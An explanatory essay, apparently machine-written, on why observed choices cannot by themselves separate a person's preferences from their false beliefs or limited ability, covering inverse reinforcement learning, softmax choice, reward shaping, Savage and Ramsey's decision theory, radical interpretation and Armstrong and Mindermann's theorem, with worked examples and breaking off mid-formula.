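# Telling false beliefs and limited ability apart from preferences when inferring goals from behaviour

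## What the observer sees and what has to be inferred

Inferring goals from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists do it when they estimate preferences from people's choices over time. Psychologists study how ordinary people do it, mostly without noticing. Machine learning researchers write programs that do it so that a recommender system or a robot can act on wishes nobody has spelled out. In all these cases, the observer sees actions and outcomes but has to infer the wants, beliefs and skills behind them.

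An outcome can follow an action because the person wanted it, because they wanted something else but were mistaken about the facts, or because they wanted something else and had the facts right but could not do better. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. An observer would see the same action whether the person falsely believes in the drug, picked up the wrong pill, or likes the side effects. Only in the last case did the person want what the pill does.

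People allow for false beliefs when they interpret everyday behaviour. Baker et al. (2017) describe a person who opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns around. Most onlookers would infer that the person had a plan based on a false belief, which looking inside corrected, rather than that the person enjoys opening doors.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who only wants to copy a person's behaviour has little need to know the true motive behind it. To help the person, though, the observer needs to know it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what this person values.

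### One press of a button

The left button on a drinks machine gives tea and the right button gives coffee. Someone presses the left button. An observer who knows how the machine works wants to infer which drink the person wanted. Before seeing the press, the observer assigns tea and coffee a probability of 0.5 each. The person has the buttons mixed up with probability 0.1 and, independently, their finger slips onto the button they didn't mean to press with probability 0.05.

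Bayes' rule combines such numbers with the evidence. The probability of an explanation after the press (its posterior) is proportional to its probability before the press (its prior) times the probability of the press if the explanation is true (the likelihood):

P(explanation | press) ∝ P(press | explanation) × P(explanation)

Four combinations of want, belief and slip end in a left press.

| Explanation of the left press | Want × belief × finger | Posterior |
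|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, knows the buttons | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.4275 | 0.855 |
| Wants coffee, has the buttons mixed up | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| Wants coffee, knows the buttons, slipped | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| Wants tea, has the buttons mixed up, slipped | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.5, the overall chance of a left press, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The two tea rows add up to 0.86, so the person probably wanted tea. The remaining 0.14 is the chance that the person wanted coffee, and about two thirds of it comes from mistakes rather than slips. Seeing tea in the cup doesn't change these probabilities, because the observer already knew what the left button does.

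A textbook chapter on *social cognition* gives a closely related example, in which a woman called Sally uses a machine that sells bagels and cookies. In one version, a working button gives a bagel nine times in ten, and a broken button gives either food at random. If Sally presses the broken button, the probability that she wants a cookie rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because someone who wanted a bagel would more likely have pressed the working one. If both buttons give cookies nine times in ten, we can't learn which food she wants from the button she presses. What we can infer from a choice depends on what else the person could have chosen, which matters below for the person who has no real alternative.

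Sally's machine also shows that when an observer knows what someone wants, her actions are evidence about what she believes. Suppose Sally says she wants a cookie and then presses the bagel button. If the observer started at even odds on whether she knows the machine, and assumes that an ignorant Sally presses at random, the probability that she knows it drops to one in six. Rawat and Rust (2026) report a similar real case in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning. Professional tennis servers plainly want to win the game, so economists were able to estimate the servers' beliefs about where to aim from their serves.

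When neither is settled, the two trade off against each other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to language models in this way. A low contribution could reflect little weight on others' outcomes, limited planning, or discounting of future benefits, and raising the probability of one explanation lowers the need for the others. To handle this, the paper computes the whole joint posterior and then sums over everything except the preferences, just as 0.855 and 0.005 were added to get 0.86 above.

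### Rewards, beliefs and planners

Most work on the problem uses the same few formal objects. A *reward function* (or utility function) represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each action in each situation. A *policy* gives the person's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. For the drinks machine, the reward might be 1 for the drink the person wants and 0 for the other, and the policy is the probability that the person presses left.

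Longer tasks need a model of how one step leads to the next. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. It usually also has a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position, and an action is a club and a type of shot. Difficult shots land less predictably, and every stroke has a reward of −1. A perfect player would follow the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t.

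In an MDP the person can see the state, but in a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) they get only observations and act on a belief, which assigns a probability p(s) to each possible state s. After an observation o, a careful reasoner updates the belief by Bayes' rule, p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s). Even a careful reasoner can have a false belief. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes the person knows everything will infer that they like walking.

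The café-goer is wrong about the state of the world, while the person with the buttons mixed up is wrong about its dynamics, meaning what an action causes. The distinction is partly a matter of how we model the problem, since we can treat the machine's wiring as a hidden state, but an observer who allows for one kind of mistake can easily forget the other.

The *planner* is the process that turns what a person wants (the reward function) into what the person does (the policy). It includes the person's beliefs, biases and limits. The same left press could come from someone who wants tea and knows which button is which, or from someone who wants coffee and has the buttons mixed up. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a policy can be split into a planner and a reward function in more than one way.

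### Good choices with random error

In machine learning, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defining it for "observed, optimal behavior". Rawat and Rust describe a later IRL model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Cognitive scientists use the term *inverse planning* for running a model of a person's planning backwards, by Bayes' rule, to infer the mental states behind their actions.

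Every such method needs an assumption about the planner, because without one an action has no bearing on a want. Perfect choice is the simplest assumption, and it breaks at the first slip: one stray press by a tea drinker would have probability zero. Most researchers therefore use *softmax choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s, b))

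Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The noise parameter α sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the 5 per cent slip at the drinks machine corresponds to an α of about 2.94. Unlike a fixed slip rate, the softmax error rate falls as the difference in reward grows. If the wanted drink were worth 2 instead of 1, the same α would give a wrong press about 0.3 per cent of the time.

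*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points to a derivation of the softmax formula in which a person starts out indifferent between the actions and can make only a limited effort to find out which is best. Softmax choice is then the best such a person can do. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reach the same formula from models in which the person always chooses the best option, but an option's value includes passing tastes that the observer cannot see. Early Bayesian work on IRL instead treated the randomness as error. The formula fits both a tea drinker who presses right by mistake one afternoon and one who presses it because of a sudden wish for coffee.

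A harder problem is that people's errors may not be random. Skalse and Abate note that nearly all IRL algorithms assume that people choose optimally or with some version of noisy optimality, though people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability. Evans and colleagues object that human errors follow patterns, since people hold persistent false beliefs, repeatedly make plans that fall short in the same ways, and are swayed by temptation in predictable directions. An observer who treats these errors as noise may conclude that a person does not value something they repeatedly failed to get.

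Models usually also assume that people's beliefs are accurate. Those in Baker and colleagues' 2009 experiments assume that the person sees the whole environment and therefore has true beliefs about it. Economists make a similar assumption, called *rational expectations*, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but it is useful because it removes an unknown that is otherwise very hard to estimate.

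### More presses, a label and a step

Suppose the person at the drinks machine orders several cups in a row, and the machine pours only after the last press, so no unexpected tea reveals a mistake along the way. The person's want and belief stay the same throughout, and each press has a separate 5 per cent risk of a slip. The person presses the left button every time. After two presses, the probability that the person wants coffee, knows the buttons and slipped both times is 0.0025. After three, the probability of a slip every time is about 0.0001.

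The probability that the person wants coffee and has the buttons mixed up, by contrast, rises from 0.095 after one press to 0.0997 after two, and then settles at 0.10. A tea drinker who knows the buttons and a coffee drinker who has them mixed up both mean to press left every time, and slip equally often, so no run of presses favours either. Their odds stay at the 9 to 1 the observer started with. Better background knowledge would change the result. If the observer knew that 80 per cent of visitors were tea drinkers, the probability would settle at about 0.027.

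An observer who assumes that the person has accurate beliefs and makes only random slips puts the probability that the person wants tea at 0.95 after one press of the left button, 0.997 after two and 0.9999 after three. If the person is the one left-presser in ten who has the buttons mixed up, each new press makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

Changing what the person believes helps, because the two explanations then predict different presses. After three left presses, the observer tells the person which button is which, and the person accepts it. If the next press is on the right, the probability that the person wants coffee rises from 0.10 to 0.68, and a second right press raises it to 0.98. If the next two presses are both on the left, the probability that the person wants tea is above 0.999.

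This depends on the person taking in the information. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the wrong layout, and who reads a label they trust to be right 99 times in 100, should end up about 92 per cent sure of the right one. But someone with no doubt about the wrong layout will learn nothing from the label and keep pressing left.

Information does not change the behaviour of someone who cannot act on it, though. Suppose the right button is too high for some people to reach, and those people would rather have tea than no drink. A coffee drinker among them presses left both before and after the explanation, but would press right if there were a step in front of the machine. If the observer gives inability a prior of 0.1, the probability that the person wants coffee is still about 0.10 after a long run of left presses before and after the explanation. An observer who had not considered the button's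 height would treat those presses as overwhelming evidence that the person prefers tea. Steinhardt and Evans warn more generally that if an observer assumes people can take an action when they cannot, they will seem to place a high value on not taking it.

Repetition deals with random error, but correcting a false belief takes information, and overcoming inability takes help or practice. A beginner golfer who keeps hitting the ball into the pond knows where the pond is and does not want the ball in it. A caddie's advice will not help much, but a season of lessons might. An observer who watches over that season sees the golfer's policy change while the goal stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, with a learner who acts badly at first and improves. It proves guarantees on recovering the reward function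 for some kinds of learner and some methods, and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

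## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from preferences

Suppose someone values carrying an umbrella at 0 in any weather, and going without one at −10 in rain and 5 in sun. They think rain and sun are equally likely, so going without has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 5 = −2.5, and they take the umbrella.

A neighbour puts the chance of rain at only 0.2 but hates getting wet. Without an umbrella, the neighbour loses 25 in rain and gains 3.125 in sun. The average is again 0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × 3.125 = −2.5, so the neighbour takes an umbrella too. An observer watching them leave the house cannot tell which one expects rain and which one hates getting wet.

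The match is not a coincidence. In standard decision theory a person picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, which adds up the utility of the action in each state of the world, weighted by how probable the person thinks that state is:

EU(a) = Σ_s p(s) u(a, s)

For any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, we can multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Each term then becomes q(s) × u(a, s) × p(s)/q(s), which equals the original term, p(s)u(a, s). For the two neighbours, the factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in rain and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in sun.

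Offering more options does not separate beliefs from preferences. If a hat is worth −4 in rain and 2 in sun to the first person, the same factors make it worth −10 and 1.25 to the neighbour. Both value the hat at −1 on average, so both rank it below the umbrella and above going without.

Evidence about the weather does not necessarily help either. Suppose both people see a patch of blue sky, which is twice as common before dry days as before wet ones. The first person's probability of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the neighbour's from 1/5 to 1/9. Going without an umbrella is now worth 0 to both, so they become indifferent at the same moment. Explaining the buttons on the drinks machine separated the tea drinker from the coffee drinker because they began with opposite beliefs and ended with the same one. The two neighbours would also have to end with the same belief to be separated this way.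 For example, if both fully accepted a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain, the first person would leave the umbrella at home and the neighbour would still take it.

### What a bet reveals

The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that the bets a person would accept on an event reveal how strongly they believe it will happen. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why the swap between probabilities and utilities undermines this idea. Any bet needs a payout, and that payout may be worth more to the person in one state than in another. Someone who buys health insurance may think illness likely, or may think it unlikely but expect to need money badly if they fall ill.

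Baccelli illustrates the difficulty with an example about two currencies that goes back to Schervish and colleagues. Suppose one unit of foreign money will be worth one unit of home money if a certain event happens, and two units if it does not. A person is indifferent between winning a sum of home money if the event happens and winning the same sum if it does not, which suggests they give the event a probability of 1/2. But the same person is also indifferent between winning two units of foreign money if the event happens and one unit if it does not. An observer who treats foreign money as having a constant value would conclude that the probability is 1/3. The observer cannot tell from the person's bets which currency, if either, has the same value to them in both cases.

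### Ramsey's coin

The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to measure beliefs and utilities together in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, the method starts from a proposition, perhaps about how a coin lands, that is *ethically neutral*, meaning that its truth or falsity does not matter to the person in itself.

Ramsey first looks for a neutral proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false. For example, someone who prefers a concert to a film could be offered a choice between "concert if heads, film if tails" and "film if heads, concert if tails". If they are indifferent, their probability for heads must be 0.5, since anyone who thought one side more likely would want the concert on that side.

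The coin can then measure utilities. Suppose the person is also indifferent between "concert if heads, evening at home if tails" and "film if heads, dinner out if tails". Both sides carry the same factor of 0.5, so we can cancel it:

U(concert) + U(home) = U(film) + U(dinner)

MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, rearrange an equation of this form to show that two differences in utility are equal. Here the concert's utility exceeds the film's by as much as dinner's exceeds that of an evening at home. Enough comparisons of this kind give a scale of utility, much as equally spaced marks make a ruler.

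Once the observer has the scale, they can measure other beliefs. Suppose the person is indifferent between something worth 3 for certain and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not, where these values already take the weather into account. The person's probability of rain is then (3 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.3.

This depends on the coin being neutral, which the person's choices cannot establish. Someone who enjoys every outing twice as much after heads as after tails, and who thinks the probability of heads is 1/3, would also be indifferent between having the concert on heads and having it on tails. Baccelli concludes that assuming a neutral event exists comes close to assuming the problem away.

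### Savage's assumption and its critics

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) became the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs. In Savage's framework, an *act* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the person ranks all the acts. To test whether the person considers events E and F equally probable, the observer picks two prizes of unequal value and offers a choice between two bets. One bet gives the better prize if E happens and the worse prize if F happens, and the other swaps the prizes. Indifference between the bets counts as a sign of equal probability. One of Savage's axioms requires the test to give the same result for any such pair of prizes.

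Savage proved that if someone's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, one probability function represents their beliefs and a utility function represents their wants. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli shows that the axioms do not guarantee this, because rescaling the utilities state by state and adjusting the probabilities to compensate produces the same ranking, which still satisfies every axiom.

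One response is to describe outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. "Getting wet on the way to a job interview" might be equally bad in any state. But Savage's method requires the person to rank acts that pair any outcome with any state, including getting wet in the rain on a day when it does not rain. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot change the weather, so the person has to imagine a world that works differently.

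The economist Jacques Drèze found in 1961 that the difficulty can disappear if a person is able to influence which state comes about. Suppose a homeowner keeps the chance of a fire at 0.1 while uninsured and lets it rise to 0.3 under a generous insurance policy. Someone who wants to swap probabilities for utilities must multiply the chance of fire by some number x and the chance of no fire by some number y. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 in both situations:

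0.1x + 0.9y = 1 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 1

The only solution is x = y = 1, which changes nothing. The umbrella example had only one equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, so it had infinitely many solutions, including the neighbour's beliefs (x = 0.4, y = 1.6).

Baccelli proves a general version of this result. It requires as many independent probability distributions as there are states. It also assumes that any cost of influencing the state is constant, and that the factors linking states to utilities do not change between acts. The result does not cover events the person cannot influence, such as the weather.

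Baccelli finds that choices can also reveal the beliefs of some people who do not maximise expected utility. Someone might think only that the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and judge each option by its worst case in that range. They would use 0.5 to assess going without an umbrella and 0.2 to assess a bet that pays out in rain. Because they use different probabilities for different options, their choices can reveal the whole range, even though they cannot control the weather. It remains hard to separate beliefs from preferences for people who do maximise expected utility, whom most theorists treat as the model of a rational person.

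Other critics of Savage's assumption looked for more data. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler derived probabilities and utilities without restricting how a person's preferences in one state relate to those in another. They continued this work with Karl Vind in a 1983 paper. In a later version of the theory, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person ranks both ordinary acts and lotteries with stated probabilities for each combination of state and prize. The neighbours would rank these lotteries differently, because a stated 20 per cent chance of rain replaces their own beliefs about rain.

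But nobody can sell a real lottery in which the seller sets the probability of rain. The extra ranking has to come from asking people what they would prefer, so this method no longer infers beliefs from choices alone. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead work within Savage's framework. They accept that many probability functions fit the person's choices and use an argument from economic theory to select one.

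### Ranking news instead of gambles

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that avoids impossible gambles. In this theory, a person ranks propositions roughly by how much they would welcome learning that each is true. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) supplied the theory's theorems on when probabilities and utilities exist and how far they are unique.

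Broome uses the example of a swim with friends, which might bring on cramp. The utility of the swim is the average of the utilities of swimming with and without cramp, weighted by how likely each would be if the person swam. The person keeps their actual beliefs about how the world works throughout.

A person's beliefs affect how welcome they find a combination of propositions. Suppose A and B are equally welcome news, C is more welcome, and no two of them can be true together. If the person thinks A is more probable than B, "A or C" will be less welcome than "B or C", because "A or C" is more likely to be true by way of its less welcome option.

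These rankings still leave some freedom. If we set the utility scale so that a proposition certain to be true has utility 0, then the same ranking fits every pair of the form

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = kU(A)/(1 + cU(A))

where k is positive and c is any number that keeps 1 + cU(A) above zero for every proposition. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, with utilities of −4 and 4. Taking c = 0.1 and k = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7 and the utilities to about −6.7 and 2.9. As long as no proposition has a utility of −10 or lower, both descriptions produce exactly the same ranking.

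There is less freedom to change the probabilities here than in the umbrella example, where any probabilities would fit, because the single number c determines every change. But the change can still be important. Rain and sun are equally likely in the first description, while sun is more than twice as likely as rain in the second. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point to the general result that any two different probability functions that fit the ranking must rank at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood.

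The probabilities become unique if the person's utilities have no upper or lower limit, since any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. But Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what such preferences would look like, so an observer could hardly check for them.

### Charity as a tie-breaker

Philosophers use the term *radical interpretation* for interpreting a stranger from scratch, without knowing their language. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means.

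Lewis proposes that the interpreter should describe Karl as a rational agent, whose every action has the highest expected utility given his beliefs and desires. If Karl takes an umbrella, both of the neighbours' explanations meet this requirement. The interpreter can choose between them using Lewis's *principle of charity*, which says that Karl should be assigned the beliefs and desires he ought to have, in practice by the interpreter's own standards. In the principle's crude form, the interpreter assigns Karl their own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow. An interpreter who thinks rain and sun equally likely would assume that Karl does too, and would conclude that Karl minds rain about as much as the first neighbour.

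Lewis favours a more generous version. Karl may have seen different evidence, so the interpreter should also ascribe to him the errors they would have made in his place. The same way of learning from evidence should lead from the interpreter's experience to the interpreter's beliefs, and from Karl's experience to Karl's. Their desires should likewise follow from a shared set of basic values, once we allow for differences in belief. Lewis asks only for an approximate match, since upbringing can change how people reason and what they value.

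Philosophers often call this idea of making people intelligible, rather than simply correct, the *principle of humanity*. It handles Steinhardt and Evans's café-goer much better than crude charity does. An interpreter who asks what the person had reason to believe will conclude that they wanted coffee and had not heard that the café had closed. Crude charity favours the view that they knew it had closed and fancied a walk.

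Donald Davidson, the philosopher most closely associated with charity, had a further unknown to work out, the meaning of the person's words. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs at the same time, and drew on the parallel with decision theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the two stages of his method in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. The interpreter first uses Jeffrey's theory, because Ramsey's gambles would require instructions in a language the person already understands. The interpreter then follows charity in assigning meanings, so that as many as possible of the sentences the person accepts come out true.

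Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that this can succeed. Three interpreters with different beliefs and values could all be charitable and still reach different conclusions about the same person. They also argue that any interpretation based on existing decision theories will leave more than one answer, fail to apply to ordinary people, or depend on information the interpreter cannot have.

Charity may also hide real mistakes. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn argues that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, traditional doubts about whether we know anything about the external world could not arise. He finds that absurd and concludes that ascribing beliefs does not require charity. The everyday version of the worry is more pressing for an observer who wants to help. Someone who takes a useless drug might have been misled by an advertisement, but an interpreter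 reluctant to ascribe false beliefs will look for something the person likes about the drug. The principle of humanity allows for a mistake caused by the advertisement, but it helps less with someone who saw good evidence and misread it.

In Bayesian terms, both principles supply a prior, such as the 9 to 1 odds that the person at the drinks machine knew what the buttons did. This prior is reasonable if most people do know, but it will be wrong about the people who need the buttons explained.

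### Counting unknowns in a longer task

Longer tasks produce more behaviour that could help separate beliefs from preferences, but they also involve many more beliefs. In a Markov decision process, the person has a belief about the chance of reaching each state from every other state under every action. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent choice probabilities that an observer could learn from unlimited data. The counts for a small task with four states and two actions are as follows.

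| Quantity | General count | Four states, two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards | states × (actions − 1) | 4 |
| Beliefs about transitions | states² × actions | 32 |
| Total unknowns | | 37 |
| Observed choice probabilities | states × (actions − 1) | 4 |

Rawat and Rust write that there are "more equations than unknowns", but they mean the reverse. They count slightly too many beliefs, because the chances of reaching the four states must add up to 1. Correcting this leaves 24 beliefs and 29 unknowns in total, still far more than the four equations. Their count of rewards is low because it assumes that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state. Without that assumption, there would be eight rewards to find.

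More data would make the four observed numbers more accurate without adding a fifth. And those numbers are only indirectly about rewards. Under softmax choice with the noise scale set to 1, they reveal differences in long-run value:

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. If someone takes the bus on 73 per cent of mornings and walks on the rest, the bus is worth about 1 more than walking. That difference combines how much the person enjoys the bus, where they think it will take them, and how much they want to be there.

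If the observer knew the person's beliefs and discount factor, we could solve for the four unknown rewards from the four observed numbers, but only if the reward of one action in each state were fixed in advance. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on readers of serial fiction, which fixes the reward for giving up on a story at zero. This seems reasonable for a reader who can walk away. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still reproduce every choice while getting the rewards wrong.

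### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows exactly what the person believes faces another ambiguity, which machine learning researchers call *reward shaping*. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the following change to the reward leaves the person's policy the same:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

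If future rewards are not discounted, adding a bonus when a person enters a state and subtracting it when they leave does not change their total reward. Suppose a commuter can take a bus to the station and then a train to the office, or walk the whole way. Reaching the office is worth 10 and walking subtracts 4, so the bus and train together are worth 10 and walking is worth 6. An observer could instead credit the commuter with 7 for riding the bus and 3 for riding the train. The total is still 10, so the commuter makes the same choice.

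The difference appears when the route changes. Suppose the bus company sends the bus to a depot with no trains, and the commuter knows it. The real commuter now walks, but one who gained 7 from the bus ride itself would still take the bus, since 7 is more than 6. The observer mistook a means for an end and could not have discovered this by watching the old route, however long they watched.

Rawat and Rust mention an extreme case in which the observer sets each reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes that action. This always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but everything people do for later benefits then counts as something they enjoy at the time. For example, a student who revises every evening would seem to love revising.

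Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. One method learned a reward that depended on how the original body moved, and the ant trained with it failed completely. A second method split what it learned into a reward and a shaping term, and kept only the reward. With that reward, the ant developed a new crawling gait. However, the mathematical guarantee for the second method covers only tasks where the result of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

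Some predictions do not require resolving the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some questions about behaviour under new conditions have the same answer for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. But an observer has to check this for each question, and the answers can differ even after an ordinary change, such as the commuter's new bus route.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

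Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations. The observer can then estimate the person's beliefs by recording what happens after each action. In the task with four states and two actions, this removes all 32 beliefs from the unknowns. Fixing the discount factor as well leaves four unknown rewards and four observed choice probabilities.

This assumption lets researchers predict how people would respond to policies unlike those in the data. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data alone could not show how people would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated alternatives. According to Rawat and Rust, the Gillingham team found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most people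 better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide pollution.

In the umbrella example, an observer who assumes correct beliefs mistakes a false belief for a preference. Suppose the real chance of rain is 0.2, but the first person, who minds getting wet only moderately, believes it is 0.5. Using 0.2, the observer finds that the person's choices fit utilities of −25 in rain and 3.125 in sun, exactly those of the neighbour who hates getting wet. The observer would therefore predict that learning the real chance of rain would not change what the person does, when in fact the person would leave the umbrella at home.

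Some methods make the assumption implicitly. *Model-free* inverse reinforcement learning does not specify the probability of moving from one state to another, and works directly from records of what the person did and what happened next. Rawat and Rust point out that this treats the person as having expected whatever tends to happen. A reader who buys the next chapter of a serial because they wrongly expect a resolution would appear to value the chapter they actually got.

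The harm this does depends on how well people know their surroundings. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which models fitted to a field experiment's control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour. Assuming correct beliefs may be a good enough approximation where people get regular feedback. But experience does not guarantee correct beliefs. Anderson and colleagues, who studied the tennis servers, attribute some professionals' poor serving strategies to distorted beliefs.

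Rawat and Rust add that there has been little work on telling irrational beliefs apart from an inability to find the best action. Someone whose beliefs are all correct may still choose badly, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on planners and rewards applies to that person too.

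## Why choices alone do not separate ability from preferences

A smoker lights a cigarette at home every evening but never smokes at work. The smoker knows what cigarettes do to the body, so false beliefs don't explain the smoking. They may want to quit but lack the self-control to do so at home, or they may enjoy smoking and see no reason to stop. A friend who wants to help should hide the cigarettes in the first case but not in the second.

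Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether unlimited data could settle such questions. They suppose that the observer knows the person's complete policy, even for situations that never come up. In the bus example, seeing the commuter on a new route would help to show what they valued about the old one. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumption, new observations can't help, because the observer can already predict every action.

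In this set-up, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person always takes the same action in the same state. The observer has to find the right pair.

### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p_π be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p_π(R) = π for every reward R. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving cigarettes, hating them or not caring either way.

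The theorem also has a converse, which says that if a planner can produce π from at least one reward, then some reward fits that planner. This is true by the definition of "can produce". An observer can therefore start with almost any view of how competent the smoker is and find preferences that explain the smoker's behaviour.

Ruling out planners that ignore their reward, on the grounds that they are not planning, would not be enough. The observer could instead choose a planner that plans perfectly for every reward except R, and returns π for R. Most people would want to reject that planner because it looks contrived, so Armstrong and Mindermann went on to ask whether a preference for simple explanations would solve the problem.

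### Three explanations that fit any policy

They began with three pairs that anyone can build from a policy without knowing anything about the person. They call these pairs *degenerate*.

One pair combines the *indifferent planner* p_π from the proof with a reward of zero for everything. Under this pair, the smoker follows a fixed routine and wants nothing.

Another explanation uses the *greedy planner*, p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever the smoker does in each state and 0 to anything else, so in this version the smoker wants to do exactly what they do.

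The last pair reverses the greedy one. It combines an *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function −R_π. Under this pair, the smoker hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

The smoker's policy covers two states, work and home, with two actions in each. The table gives the reward for each action under the three degenerate pairs and under the more sensible explanation that the smoker wants to quit but gives in at home.

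| Explanation | Abstain at work (done) | Smoke at work | Abstain at home | Smoke at home (done) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wants to quit, gives in at home | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At work, the greedy planner compares 1 for abstaining with 0 for smoking, and abstains. At home it compares 0 with 1, and smokes. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 with 0 in both places and takes the −1, so it also abstains at work and smokes at home. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but a helper would act very differently depending on which one they accepted. Under the indifferent pair, there is nothing to help with. Under the greedy pair, the helper would keep the smoker supplied at home. Under the anti-greedy pair, they would provide cigarettes at work and none at home. The helper would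 hide the cigarettes at home and otherwise leave the smoker alone only under the explanation in the last row.

### How much a helper can lose

The *regret* of a plan is the difference between the best total reward anyone could have achieved and the total the plan achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

Suppose a helper decides whether the smoker smokes on one occasion at work and one at home. The reward on each occasion is between −1 and 1, so the total is between −2 and 2, and the largest possible regret is 4. For any fixed plan, some reward function gives −1 to both chosen actions and 1 to both rejected ones, so the helper's regret is 4. Tossing a coin on each occasion is safer because the expected regret is never more than 2.

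No plan can guarantee less than that. Armstrong and Mindermann take the result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that receive an unreliable signal about their reward. For every plan π,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

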